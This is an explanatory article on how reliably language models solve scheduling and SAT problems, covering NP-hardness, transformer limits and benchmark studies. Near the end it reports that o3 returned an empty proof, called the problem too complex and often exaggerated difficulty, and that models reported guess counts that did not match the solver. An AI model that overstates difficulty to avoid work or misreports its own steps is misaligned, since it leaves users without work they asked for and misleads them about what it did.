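# How reliably language models solve planning and scheduling problems under tight constraints

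## What these problems are and what NP-hardness does and does not say

Solving a planning or scheduling problem means deciding which jobs happen when, and with which people and equipment, without breaking a list of rules. Hospitals face such problems when they draw up nurse rosters, airlines when they assign crews to flights, and builders when they put the steps of a project in order. Planners have long used specialised software for large cases. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tried language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which read a description of the problem in words and write out a plan. Results range from near-perfect scores to almost complete failure, depending on the model and the task.

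The general problems behind rosters and project schedules are NP-hard, and discussions of these results often start from that fact. NP-hardness has an exact meaning, and it supports fewer conclusions about language models than people tend to draw.

### Rules, feasible plans and good plans

Computer scientists call a problem of this kind a constraint satisfaction problem. It has unknowns (say, the start time of each job), a range of values for each unknown, and constraints that link them. A *hard constraint* is a rule that a valid plan must not break, such as a deadline or a machine's capacity. A plan that satisfies every hard constraint is *feasible*, even if it is a poor plan. An *instance* is one case of a general problem with its own numbers, such as rostering one ward for next week.

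Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, a set of scheduling tests for language models, write the core of project scheduling as two conditions. Job $i$ starts at time $s_i$ and lasts $p_i$. If job $j$ has to wait for job $i$, then

$$s_j \ge s_i + p_i .$$

Let $A(t)$ be the set of jobs under way at time $t$, where a job counts from its start up to, but not including, its end. If job $i$ uses $q_{i,r}$ units of a resource $r$ (a crew, a crane), and $c_r(t)$ units are available at time $t$, then at every moment

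$$\sum_{i \in A(t)} q_{i,r} \le c_r(t).$$

Jobs running at the same time may not together use more of a resource than is available. The harder instances add earliest start times, deadlines, periods when a resource is unavailable, and pairs of jobs that may not overlap.

Jain and Wetter score a schedule only on whether it is feasible. Many users also want a plan to be optimal, meaning the shortest or cheapest. The usual measure is the *optimality gap*, the percentage by which a feasible plan is worse than the best known one. The gap is meaningless for a plan that breaks a rule. For example, a two-hour schedule that puts one forklift in two places at once can't be carried out, so its length can't be usefully compared with that of a feasible schedule.

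### Cheap to check, expensive to find

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as instances get larger. The class *P* contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Sorting a list is in P. If the work grows with the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the work, which is tolerable. If the work grows exponentially, each added item can double it.

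*NP*, short for "nondeterministic polynomial time", is a class of yes-or-no problems. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a project has a feasible schedule is in NP because the schedule itself is the evidence. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is NP-hard and also in NP. The textbook NP-complete problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, and at least one term in every clause must be true. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has a satisfying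 assignment, which is NP-complete, and producing that assignment, which is NP-hard. Finding a shortest project schedule is NP-hard in the same sense.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists believe they do. If P and NP differ, no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Anyone can check a proposed schedule by going through the rules one at a time, and a short program can do it instantly. Jain and Wetter use such a program, a *verifier*, to test each schedule for order, resource use, time limits and forbidden overlaps. But there is no comparable evidence for a claim that no schedule exists. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, notes that a formula with no satisfying assignment lacks a comparably short certificate, and uses families of formulas whose shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially. Resolution is the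 style of inference underlying most SAT solvers. One family encodes the statement that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes, one to a hole. A person can refute this at once by counting, while resolution needs exponentially many steps, so the length of a proof depends a good deal on the method of proof.

A user can quickly check a timetable, but generally has to trust a claim that the job is impossible or run a search to verify it. The same is true of claims of optimality, because "313 minutes is the shortest possible" implies that no schedule of 312 minutes exists.

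### Moving two racks

In one small example, a company has to move two server racks between data centres, and each rack goes through five steps in order. Jain and Wetter print this instance in their appendix as a sample of what the models receive, but the working below is this reference's own.

| Step | Needs | Rack 1 | Rack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | IT team | 27 min | 26 min |
| Unrack | Forklift, data-centre crew | 40 min, not before minute 4 | 20 min, done by minute 52 |
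| Transport | Convoy | 33 min | 58 min, not before minute 32 |
| Install | Forklift, data-centre crew | 45 min | 41 min, not before minute 43, done by minute 300 |
| Test | IT team, network engineers | 32 min | 34 min |

There is one forklift and one convoy. The IT team and the network engineers can each handle two jobs at once, and the data-centre crew can handle three. The convoy is unavailable in minutes 41–88 and 169–203. Rack 2 must be shut down before testing starts on rack 1. The prompt also lists five pairs of forklift jobs that may not overlap.

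If rack 1 used the forklift first, its unracking would last until at least minute 67, because its shutdown cannot finish before minute 27. Rack 2 would then come off at minute 87 at the earliest, past its limit of 52. Rack 2 therefore uses the forklift first, from minute 26 to 46, and rack 1 uses it from 46 to 86.

By then the convoy has gone out of service, and neither rack can leave before minute 88. Service then runs for 81 minutes, until minute 169. The two trips together take 91 minutes, so one rack travels then and the other waits until minute 203.

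Suppose rack 1 goes first. It has the shorter trip, and "shortest job first" is a common rule of thumb. Rack 1 travels from 88 to 121 and clears its test by 198, which looks like good progress. Rack 2 travels from 203 to 261 and its installation ends at 302, two minutes past the deadline. Nothing after the convoy decision can recover those two minutes, so the only way out is to go back and reverse it. With rack 2 first, everything fits:

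| Job | Minutes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rack 2 shutdown | 0–26 | IT team has two jobs, its limit |
| Rack 1 shutdown | 0–27 | Same two jobs |
| Rack 2 unrack | 26–46 | Follows shutdown; done before 52 |
| Rack 1 unrack | 46–86 | Follows shutdown; after minute 4; forklift free from 46 |
| Rack 2 transport | 88–146 | Rack ready since 46; after minute 32; convoy in service 88–169 |
| Rack 2 install | 146–187 | Follows transport; after minute 43; done before 300; forklift free since 86 |
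| Rack 2 test | 187–221 | Follows installation; IT team and engineers free |
| Rack 1 transport | 203–236 | Rack ready since 86; convoy back in service at 203 |
| Rack 1 install | 236–281 | Follows transport; forklift free since 187 |
| Rack 1 test | 281–313 | Follows installation; rack 2 shut down since 26 |

The forklift works in minutes 26–46, 46–86, 146–187 and 236–281. No two of these intervals overlap, so none of the five forbidden pairs occurs. Under the resource formula above, a job that ends at minute 46 frees the forklift at that minute. The crew never has more than one job at a time, and the two tests do not overlap.

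The plan is also the shortest possible. Every feasible plan sends rack 2 first, so rack 1 cannot leave before minute 203, and it still needs 33 + 45 + 32 = 110 minutes after that. The proof is short because the forklift and the convoy each had only two possible orders. With ten racks the convoy alone has 3,628,800 possible orders, and with twenty it has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but the timetable for twenty racks has only a hundred lines to check.

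### Search failure and execution error

A planner can get this instance wrong in two ways. A *search failure* occurs when it misses a valid combination that it could find only by trying alternatives and undoing an early choice. For example, it might send rack 1 first, apply every rule correctly, arrive at minute 302, and either give up or submit the late plan. An *execution error* occurs when it breaks or misremembers a stated rule, or makes a mistake in a step, which it could have avoided without any search. It would make this kind of error if it put rack 2 on the convoy at minute 46, as soon as the rack is ready, although the prompt lists the convoy as unavailable from minute 41 to 88.

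The appendix of *R-ConstraintBench* contains a failed schedule that a model wrote for a different instance, with eight tasks, and the failure looks like execution error. Task 6 needs no resource, but the model assigned it Resource 1 and so put two tasks on a resource with room for one. The model also overlapped four pairs of tasks that the prompt lists as exclusive, and it reported a total length of 23 although the last task ends at 27. Finding a valid schedule would not have required deep search. Every rule holds if task 6 runs at 14–20 without the resource, task 4 at 20–26, task 8 at 26–28 and task 7 at 28–36, while the other four tasks stay where the model put them.

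The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More computing time, or a *solver* (a program that searches systematically for a feasible or optimal solution), helps with search. Neither helps much if the model misreads the list of closures, because it would pass its mistake on to the solver.

A finished plan does not always show whether the model failed in its search or in its arithmetic. For example, a model might send rack 1 first and then write "261–300" for an installation that lasts 41 minutes. A verifier would report a wrong duration, which looks like an arithmetic slip, though the original mistake was the order of the convoy. Jain and Wetter's verifier sorts failures by the type of rule broken, which is useful, but either kind of error can lead to a broken deadline. Telling them apart requires either the model's written steps or an instance designed to make one kind of error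 impossible, such as a problem that needs no search.

### Why NP-hardness predicts little about a language model

NP-hardness concerns how the work grows in the worst case as instances grow without limit. It implies nothing about how hard it is to solve any single instance, such as one with ten jobs. The two-rack problem, for example, belongs to an NP-hard family, but a person can solve it on paper.

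NP-hardness also applies to every algorithm. If P and NP differ, solvers, human dispatchers and language models all lack a fast method that always works, so NP-hardness cannot by itself explain why one of them fails where another succeeds. Jain and Wetter ran a solver on each instance they generated and discarded those without a feasible schedule, so standard software had already found a feasible schedule for every instance on which a model failed.

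Many instances of NP-hard problems are easy. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, point out that programs often solve very large 3-SAT instances efficiently in practice, and credit decades of work on techniques suited to the instances that actually occur. Difficulty also depends on how tight the constraints are, though tighter constraints do not always make a problem harder. In the rack example, the minute-52 deadline shortens the search because it settles the order of the forklift. If the deadline for installing rack 2 is minute 302 or later, both convoy orders work, so a planner can succeed by luck. If it is between 187 and 301, only one order works. If it is earlier than 187, no schedule exists, because the convoy leaves at 88 at the earliest, the trip takes 58 minutes and the installation takes 41. Random 3-SAT formulas similarly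 have a hard band between two easy regions.

Language models also fail on problems that are not NP-hard. When the only rules are of the form "this job before that one", a program can find a valid order in time proportional to the number of jobs plus the number of rules. Jain and Wetter included 8,000 such instances, which they state are not NP-complete. Four of their nine models still failed on most of them, and NP-hardness cannot explain those failures.

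Verma argues that classical hardness depends on both the instance and the particular solver, and that anyone who uses it to predict a language model's failures should first show that it carries over. That seems right. Whether it carries over is an empirical question, though theory can help establish what the models could do in principle.

### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), passes them through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is, and outputs the next token. To write more, it runs again with the new token added to the sequence. A model that has to answer in one pass therefore performs the same number of consecutive steps for two racks as for two hundred.

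A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC$^0$. Roughly, these are the problems that a machine can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages if it has enough processors. Merrill and Sabharwal derived this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) and built on it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They traced the limit to the high parallelism that makes it practical to train transformers at huge scale, and any equally parallel successor would probably face similar restrictions. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to numerical precision far beyond practical levels, so using more precise numbers in practice would not remove the limit.

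Under standard conjectures, TC$^0$ excludes some ordinary problems, such as deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point of a network to another. In a project plan, this means deciding whether a chain of intermediate jobs requires job A to finish before job Z. Peng and colleagues add 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, two restricted forms of SAT that lie in P. They show that a transformer's single pass needs only memory that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and mathematicians believe that these problems need more. So the one-pass limit applies even to problems that are well below NP-hard and that a conventional program solves easily.

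Peng and colleagues also prove a limit with explicit numbers, for a single layer. The prompt lists the mother of each of $n$ people and the profession of each mother, and the question is the profession of John's mother. Information about the list of professions reaches the place of the answer through $H$ attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions), and each head carries $d+1$ numbers of $p$ bits. An arbitrary list of this kind contains $n \log_2 n$ bits. If

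$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n,$$

the layer has to get some questions wrong. To put a size on it, take 96 heads, $d = 128$ and 16-bit numbers: the layer can carry about 198,000 bits, and the list outgrows it at roughly 14,000 names. That is a long roster. Real models also stack many layers, and although *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) takes the argument to $L$ layers, it needs a longer chain of lookups to do so. Peng and colleagues themselves describe such complexity results as "mere warnings", partly because they hold only beyond some unknown size and rest on unproven conjectures.

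A language model can solve harder problems if it writes intermediate steps before it answers. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to produce a long chain of such steps. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so $T$ tokens allow $T$ consecutive stages of computation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that $T$ steps are enough to compute anything that a logical circuit with $T$ gates can compute. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks such as repeated squaring and the composition of permutations. A few layers were enough when the networks could write intermediate steps, but otherwise they failed or needed great depth. Merrill and Sabharwal find that allowing intermediate steps adds little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number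 may grow polynomially, a somewhat idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

A schedule can be checked in polynomial time, so a language model that writes out each step of the check can, in principle, do it correctly. No known method always finds a schedule in polynomial time, and the number of steps that a model or a conventional solver needs may grow exponentially in bad cases.

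Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) show in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer can carry out the search itself. They worked out the weights of a network with seven layers and five heads per layer that decides every 3-SAT formula up to a chosen size. The network writes down a guess for one variable, then adds any values that follow from it. If it reaches a contradiction, it writes a "backtrack" token and tries the opposite value. It checks all the clauses at once. Each clause and the current assignment are encoded as lists of zeros and ones, and multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of terms in the clause that the assignment makes true. If that number is at least one for every clause, the assignment satisfies the formula. Attention heads are well suited to this operation, which suggests that comparing a candidate with many rules at once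 is not a weakness of the architecture, at least when the rules are presented this tidily.

For $p$ variables, the written search can take up to $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ steps, or about 42 million for 20 variables. It never exceeded $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$ steps, or about 485 for 20 variables, on the random formulas that Pan and colleagues tried. The network they built from these weights made no mistakes on their test formulas, which had 4 to 20 variables.

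These results all concern what some setting of the weights can do, and the proofs don't guarantee that training will find that setting. Hazra and colleagues likewise distinguish the capacity to reason from having learned to reason. Pan and colleagues tested the difference directly by training conventional transformers of 70 and 160 million parameters on half a million formulas each, with the correct search written out. The formulas had either 6–10 or 11–15 variables. On new formulas of the sizes seen in training, the networks gave the right verdict more than 99 percent of the time, even when the formulas came from a different random distribution. Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables, although the hand-built network solved the same formulas without error. The hand-built network also has a limit, since its weights suit a stated maximum number of variables and a larger formula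 needs a larger network, but the trained networks failed well below that limit.

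## Logic formulas: does model accuracy follow mathematical difficulty?

Random logic formulas offer the most controlled test of whether language models fail because a problem is mathematically hard. An experimenter can generate thousands of new formulas, choose how tightly constrained each one is, and get the right answer from a solver almost instantly. Hazra and colleagues used them in April 2025 to test whether language models had learned to reason, and researchers have since questioned what such a test measures.

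### Random 3-SAT and its threshold

One of Hazra and colleagues' prompts presents 3-SAT as a group ordering a meal. Six people choose among five dishes. A person is content if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. Each dish is a variable, true if the group orders it, and each person is a clause. In the table, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Person | Likes | Dislikes | Clause |
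|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | nachos, ratatouille | pie | N ∨ R ∨ ¬P |
| Ada | pie | burger, ravioli | P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬V |
| Zoe | ravioli | pie, burger | V ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B |
| Arun | ratatouille | pie, nachos | R ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬N |
| Ula | ratatouille | ravioli, nachos | R ∨ ¬V ∨ ¬N |
| Ying | nachos, ratatouille | burger | N ∨ R ∨ ¬B |

Ordering ratatouille pleases Jay, Arun, Ula and Ying, and leaving out the burger pleases Ada and Zoe, so the other three dishes then make no difference. In total, 16 of the 32 possible orders please everyone, so tossing a coin for each dish would work half the time.

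This formula is easy because it has few clauses for its number of variables. With $m$ clauses and $n$ variables, the clause-to-variable ratio is $\alpha = m/n$, here 6/5 or 1.2. A random assignment breaks a given clause only if all three of its terms come out false, which has a probability of 1/8. A random formula therefore has on average

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

satisfying assignments. This number falls below one when $\alpha$ passes $\ln 2 / \ln(8/7)$, or about 5.19. Most formulas lose their last solution earlier than that, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull the average up. Hazra and colleagues give the turning point as about 4.267. In large random formulas, almost every one below that ratio has a solution and almost none above it does. Researchers call this sudden change a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

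Mathematicians have worked for decades to prove the satisfiability threshold that simulations show. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that large random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost always unsatisfiable, but describes the existence of a single fixed threshold for 3-SAT as an open question. A slightly later exposition, *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026), presents OpenAI's resolution of the general conjecture. Tests of language models use small formulas, for which the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable is gradual in any case.

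Formulas near the threshold take solvers the most work. A typical solver guesses and backtracks, much like the network that Pan and colleagues built by hand. Each contradiction it reaches is called a *conflict*, and modern solvers record a new clause after each one to avoid repeating the mistake. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, counted the guesses that the solver MiniSat made on formulas with 75 variables. The count was low at small ratios, peaked near 4.26 and fell again. When there are few clauses, almost any sequence of guesses leads to a solution. When there are many, a contradiction appears after a few guesses, which lets the solver rule out whole groups of assignments at once. In between, a solver can make many more guesses after a wrong one before it reaches a contradiction.

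### Ten variables and the claim that models cannot reason

Hazra and colleagues tested language models on about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and 110 clauses, at clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. They presented each formula either as a menu problem or as a raw list of clauses. The model had to give a satisfying assignment or report that none exists. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent in the hard region, where some formulas have a solution and others do not. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help there.

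DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy ones. It was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, the two restricted forms that lie in P. The paper's 2024 version, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, concluded that language models are "incapable of performing true reasoning". The 2025 version says R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

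The hardness of 3-SAT doesn't support the earlier conclusion, even for the weaker models. Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments. A ten-variable formula near the threshold has 43 clauses, and a program checking them in order would reject a typical wrong assignment after about eight. Trying every assignment therefore takes roughly 8,000 clause checks, which is trivial for a computer. Writing out all those checks in words would exceed the 8,000 to 16,000 tokens that the non-reasoning models could write, but a search that works out the consequences of each guess is far shorter. The limit that Pan and colleagues observed for their hand-built network is about 139 steps at ten variables. Exponential growth has little effect at this size, so it cannot explain a score of 10 percent.

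That score is also lower than the 50% a program would get by always answering "impossible" at the ratio in the hard region where half the formulas have no solution. The models must usually have either given an assignment that broke a clause or missed a solution that existed.

A simpler explanation for the dip is that solutions become rarer as the ratio rises. By the formula above, a random ten-variable formula has about 71 solutions at a ratio of 2 and about three at 4.3. A model that made a plausible guess and adjusted it slightly, without searching, would therefore do worse at higher ratios. Consistent with this, Hazra and colleagues found that the non-reasoning models did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, in both the easy and hard regions. R1's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the share.

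Small errors could have a similar effect. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rough model in which each clause is right with probability $p_c$, independently of the others, so all $m$ clauses are right with probability $p_c^m$. If $p_c$ is 95 percent, a formula with 43 clauses succeeds 11 percent of the time. The 95 percent is only illustrative, and clauses that share variables are not independent. Still, a score near 10 percent is compatible with a fairly good success rate on each clause.

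Neither account explains why accuracy rises again at high ratios, where solutions are rarest and clauses most numerous. Almost every formula there is unsatisfiable, and an empty answer to an unsatisfiable formula counts as correct even if the model gave up. In one transcript in the appendix, a model called its formula impractical to solve by hand and returned an empty answer. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate long inputs with unsatisfiability.

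The written steps give better evidence of what went wrong. On one satisfiable formula, GPT-4o's error was a clear search failure. It went through the clauses in order, fixing values to satisfy each one, and when it reached a clause that its earlier choices had made false, it declared the formula unsatisfiable without trying to change those choices. R1 did backtrack on the same formula and used several of solvers' rules of thumb, but it stopped with part of the search tree unexplored and gave the same wrong answer. It also made execution errors. After backtracking, it treated a variable as still having a value that it had just removed, and elsewhere it considered only 47 of 48 clauses. So a single wrong answer from R1 could involve both search and execution failures.

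R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of intermediate steps, more than the other models. But the other models do not seem to have been limited by length, because their answers hardly grew longer as the formulas did, while R1's grew steadily. R1 was also less orderly on menus than on raw clauses. It had trouble turning the likes and dislikes into a form it could search systematically, although the underlying problem was identical.

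Another test from April 2025 also found that reasoning models were far more accurate than a non-reasoning model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) used random 3-SAT formulas with 4 to 15 variables. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96.1 percent, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.9 percent, and R1 scored 81.3 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 12.9 percent. Even the reasoning models' accuracy dropped significantly on hard formulas with more than ten variables.

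Accuracy can dip near a phase transition even when the problem is not NP-hard. The non-reasoning models that Hazra and colleagues tested were also less accurate on 2-SAT near its threshold of one clause per variable, although a program can solve 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the formula. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found the same pattern on an even simpler problem, in which the model is told which pairs of variables are equivalent and must follow a chain of these links to decide whether another pair is equivalent too. Errors peaked where random links begin to join most of the variables into one large group. GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 still kept their error rate at about 1 percent with 144 variables.

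### Formulas of equal density and unequal difficulty

In random formulas, the effort a solver needs varies with the ratio of clauses to variables. A model's accuracy could therefore dip near a ratio of 4.267 even if the model reacted only to the ratio, which is visible in the formula, and not to the amount of search required. In July 2026, Verma set out to separate the two using formulas that look equally dense but take a solver very different amounts of work.

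The formulas are of a type named after the mathematician Grigori Tseitin, and they describe a network of points joined by lines. Each line is a variable, and each point has a rule that the number of true lines meeting there must be odd or must be even. The smallest useful example is a triangle whose three corners must all have an odd number. Each true line is counted at both ends, so the three counts must add up to an even number. Three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so no assignment works. For the same reason, no assignment works for any connected network in which an odd number of points must have an odd count.

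A solver has to establish this from clauses, which are a clumsy way to express odd and even. Where three lines meet, the rule forbids four of the eight combinations of values. Each clause can forbid only one combination, so the rule takes four clauses. A rule about ten lines would take 512. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that resolution cannot directly add up odd and even numbers and must simulate this addition through large intermediate clauses.

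The size of those clauses depends on the shape of the network. One of the shapes Verma used is a ladder. A solver can work along it from one end, keeping track of only the few lines that join the finished part to the rest. The other shape is an *expander*, a network so well connected that any split into two large parts cuts many lines. Intermediate clauses then involve many variables, and mathematicians have proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps.

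The two kinds of formula look similar when written out. Expander formulas have 2.67 clauses per variable. Ladder formulas have slightly fewer, between about 2.4 and 2.6 at the sizes the models received, because each of a ladder's four corners joins only two lines. No clause in either kind has more than three terms, and every formula is unsatisfiable.

For the solver Glucose, the difference grew quickly with formula size. At about 60 variables, it met an average of 51 times as many conflicts on the expander formulas as on the ladders. The expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers. If the same mathematical difficulty affected language models, they should be more accurate on the ladders. To support this prediction, Verma required a gap of at least 20 percentage points in two of the three models, and accuracy also had to tend to fall as conflicts increased. Each model judged 243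 formulas, 60 of each main kind and three of the pigeonhole kind.

| Formulas | Median solver conflicts at about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable (ratio 3) | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, unsatisfiable (ratio 6) | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 157 at 30 variables | 100% | 33% | 100% |
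| **Ladder minus expander** | | **+20 points** | **−32 points** | **+17 points** |

The combined gap was +1.7 points (*p* = 0.74), so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. No model met all the conditions. Every model had its lowest or nearly lowest accuracy on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which are the easiest unsatisfiable ones for a solver. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, correct answers were slightly more common on those that took the solver more work.

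However, the average obscures a difference between models. Llama 3.3 did better on ladders and Llama 4 did much better on expanders, and either gap alone would be unlikely by chance. The shape of the network, or something that varies with it, such as the short clauses at the corners of a ladder, apparently affected their answers in opposite directions.

The test had only a limited ability to detect an effect of mathematical difficulty. The models' verdicts were already poor at small sizes, so Verma compared them on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, where the solver's conflicts differed by a factor of about 3.5. The models also had to answer only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", without an assignment or a proof, so a correct answer could be a guess. Llama 4 called practically every random formula satisfiable, including those that weren't. If a model can barely solve the problem, there is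 little reason to expect its errors to track solver effort. The result still undermines solver effort as an explanation for the failures of such models, but it doesn't show whether solver effort predicts the errors of a strong reasoning model. The one reasoning model that Verma ran on this comparison, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 189 of its 243 formulas.

In a preliminary study, *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) were more favourable to the idea that model accuracy follows mathematical difficulty. They also used Tseitin formulas, and found that families with different structures could differ substantially in difficulty for language models even when they had the same number of clauses. They propose using the length of the shortest proof to diagnose models' failures on such formulas. But as Verma points out, the families also differed in number of variables, input length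 and clause width, any of which might make a formula harder for a language model to process. Neither result supports judging difficulty by the number of clauses alone.

### Renaming the variables

The most striking result of the same work concerns *surface form*, the wording, naming and order used to present an instance, which can vary without changing its solutions. Verma used the pigeonhole formulas, in which there is one more pigeon than there are holes. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) sets out the usual encoding, with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. One group of clauses requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another forbids two pigeons from sharing a hole. With eight pigeons and seven holes, this gives 56 variables and 204 clauses in a very regular pattern.

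For each of five sizes, from three holes to seven, Verma kept the standard version and made 15 variants by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the terms within them. Neither change affects whether the formula has a solution or how long its shortest resolution proof is. Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right, including the one with 56 variables, but only about 5 of the 75 variants. Its accuracy fell by 87 to 100 percentage points at each size, averaging 93.

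Llama 3.3 may have recognised a famous formula and remembered the answer. Verma tested this with formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas but have a solution. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19 percent of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2 percent of random formulas of the same size and density. The gap suggests recognition, but it fell short of the threshold Verma had set for drawing that conclusion, and the model did not make this error on most of the lookalikes. Shuffling also makes the problem harder for a careful reasoner, who must work out which variables stand for which pigeons and holes before refuting the formula by counting. The finding is still a reason for caution about relying on the original score, since a solver would have handled either version.

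Llama 4 showed no comparable effect, because it got the standard versions wrong as well. Llama 3.3 declined at all five sizes, but a two-sided sign test on five sizes cannot give a *p*-value below 0.0625, so the decline cannot reach conventional significance. Verma worked alone and could not show that the plan for this part of the study predated its results. The drop is still large enough that the check is important to repeat, and it is easy to do. Anyone testing a model on rosters could rename the staff, reorder the rules and see whether the model still finds a feasible plan.

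### Where reasoning models spend their effort

A model might write more on harder formulas even if its verdicts are no more accurate, so Verma also compared how many tokens the models wrote. This comparison could include one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 9,998 on ladder formulas and 8,385 on expanders, although expanders took the solver more effort. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote more on expanders (19,976 against 17,889), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The three non-reasoning models showed no consistent relation between length and solver effort either. Llama 3.3, for example, wrote a median of 555 tokens for one kind of formula and 557 for the other.

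Nemotron wrote its longest answers for the random unsatisfiable formulas, which Glucose could refute after a few dozen conflicts at most. At the lower limit, it used its entire allowance on all 28 for which it gave a verdict, and was right on only 3.6 percent of that family. It was right on every satisfiable random formula. R1 had behaved similarly a year earlier. Hazra and colleagues report that it kept writing long answers even at high ratios, where solvers finish quickly, because it tried one strategy after another before answering that there was no solution.

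A likely reason is that conflicts are a poor measure of how much work a language model has to do. At a ratio of 6, a formula with 24 variables has 144 clauses. Glucose needs few guesses to refute it because it can work out the consequences of each guess across all those clauses with very little computation. A language model has to find the relevant clauses and write down what follows, and it may make a mistake each time. If the formula is satisfiable, the model can also stop as soon as it finds a solution, but it has no such stopping point if the formula is unsatisfiable. The token counts fit this explanation, although neither experiment tested it directly.

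### Formulas with no solution

Many overall scores are misleading because models so often call unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models random formulas with 75 variables, at ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they scored close to 100 percent at 3.5, where that answer is almost always right, and close to zero at ratios of 5 or more, where it is almost always wrong. Results from the lower ratios alone would have suggested that these models could solve 75-variable formulas. The researchers also asked each model to report how many guesses and conflicts it had gone through, and the reported counts did not follow the solver's curve.

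To remove this loophole, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas. They started from an unsatisfiable formula with a ratio between 3.5 and 4.0, where satisfiable ones are the norm, and made one small edit. They reversed a term, replaced a variable or deleted a clause, and used MiniSat to confirm that the edited version had a solution. A model gets credit only if it judges both members of a pair correctly. Over $M$ pairs, the score is

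$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with both verdicts correct}}{M},$$

where ADR stands for "accurate differentiation rate". A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50 percent on such pairs and an ADR of zero. Coin tosses would give 50 percent and 0.25. Non-reasoning models typically fell below 0.2 once the formulas had 25 variables, although their accuracy remained around 50 percent.

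The same bias toward answering "satisfiable" appears in other studies. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that at the difficulty levels it calls the frontier, Llama3-70B was right on 53 percent of satisfiable formulas and 16 percent of unsatisfiable ones. It wrongly called 80 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, and changing the prompt did not remove the error. On *SATBench*, a 2025 set of 2,100 logic puzzles based on SAT formulas, the strongest model tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, reached only 65 percent accuracy on the hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where guessing would give 50 percent.

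*The Tell-Tale Trace* reports that in many of these cases, Llama models and the open OLMo models presented a complete assignment as a solution to a formula that has none. Such an assignment must leave at least one clause false, and reading through the clauses once would show which, so submitting it is an execution error whatever else went wrong. The equivalent in planning would be a model returning a complete roster for a ward with too few nurses to cover its shifts. The roster would contain a violation that a verifier would catch.

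The opposite error, calling a formula unsatisfiable when it has a solution, is harder to catch because the model gives no assignment to check. Asking for a proof would help, but models do not always supply one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which tested written proofs, reports that OpenAI's o3 returned an empty proof with a note that the problem was too complex, and that o3 often exaggerated the difficulty of such problems.

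### Larger formulas and newer models

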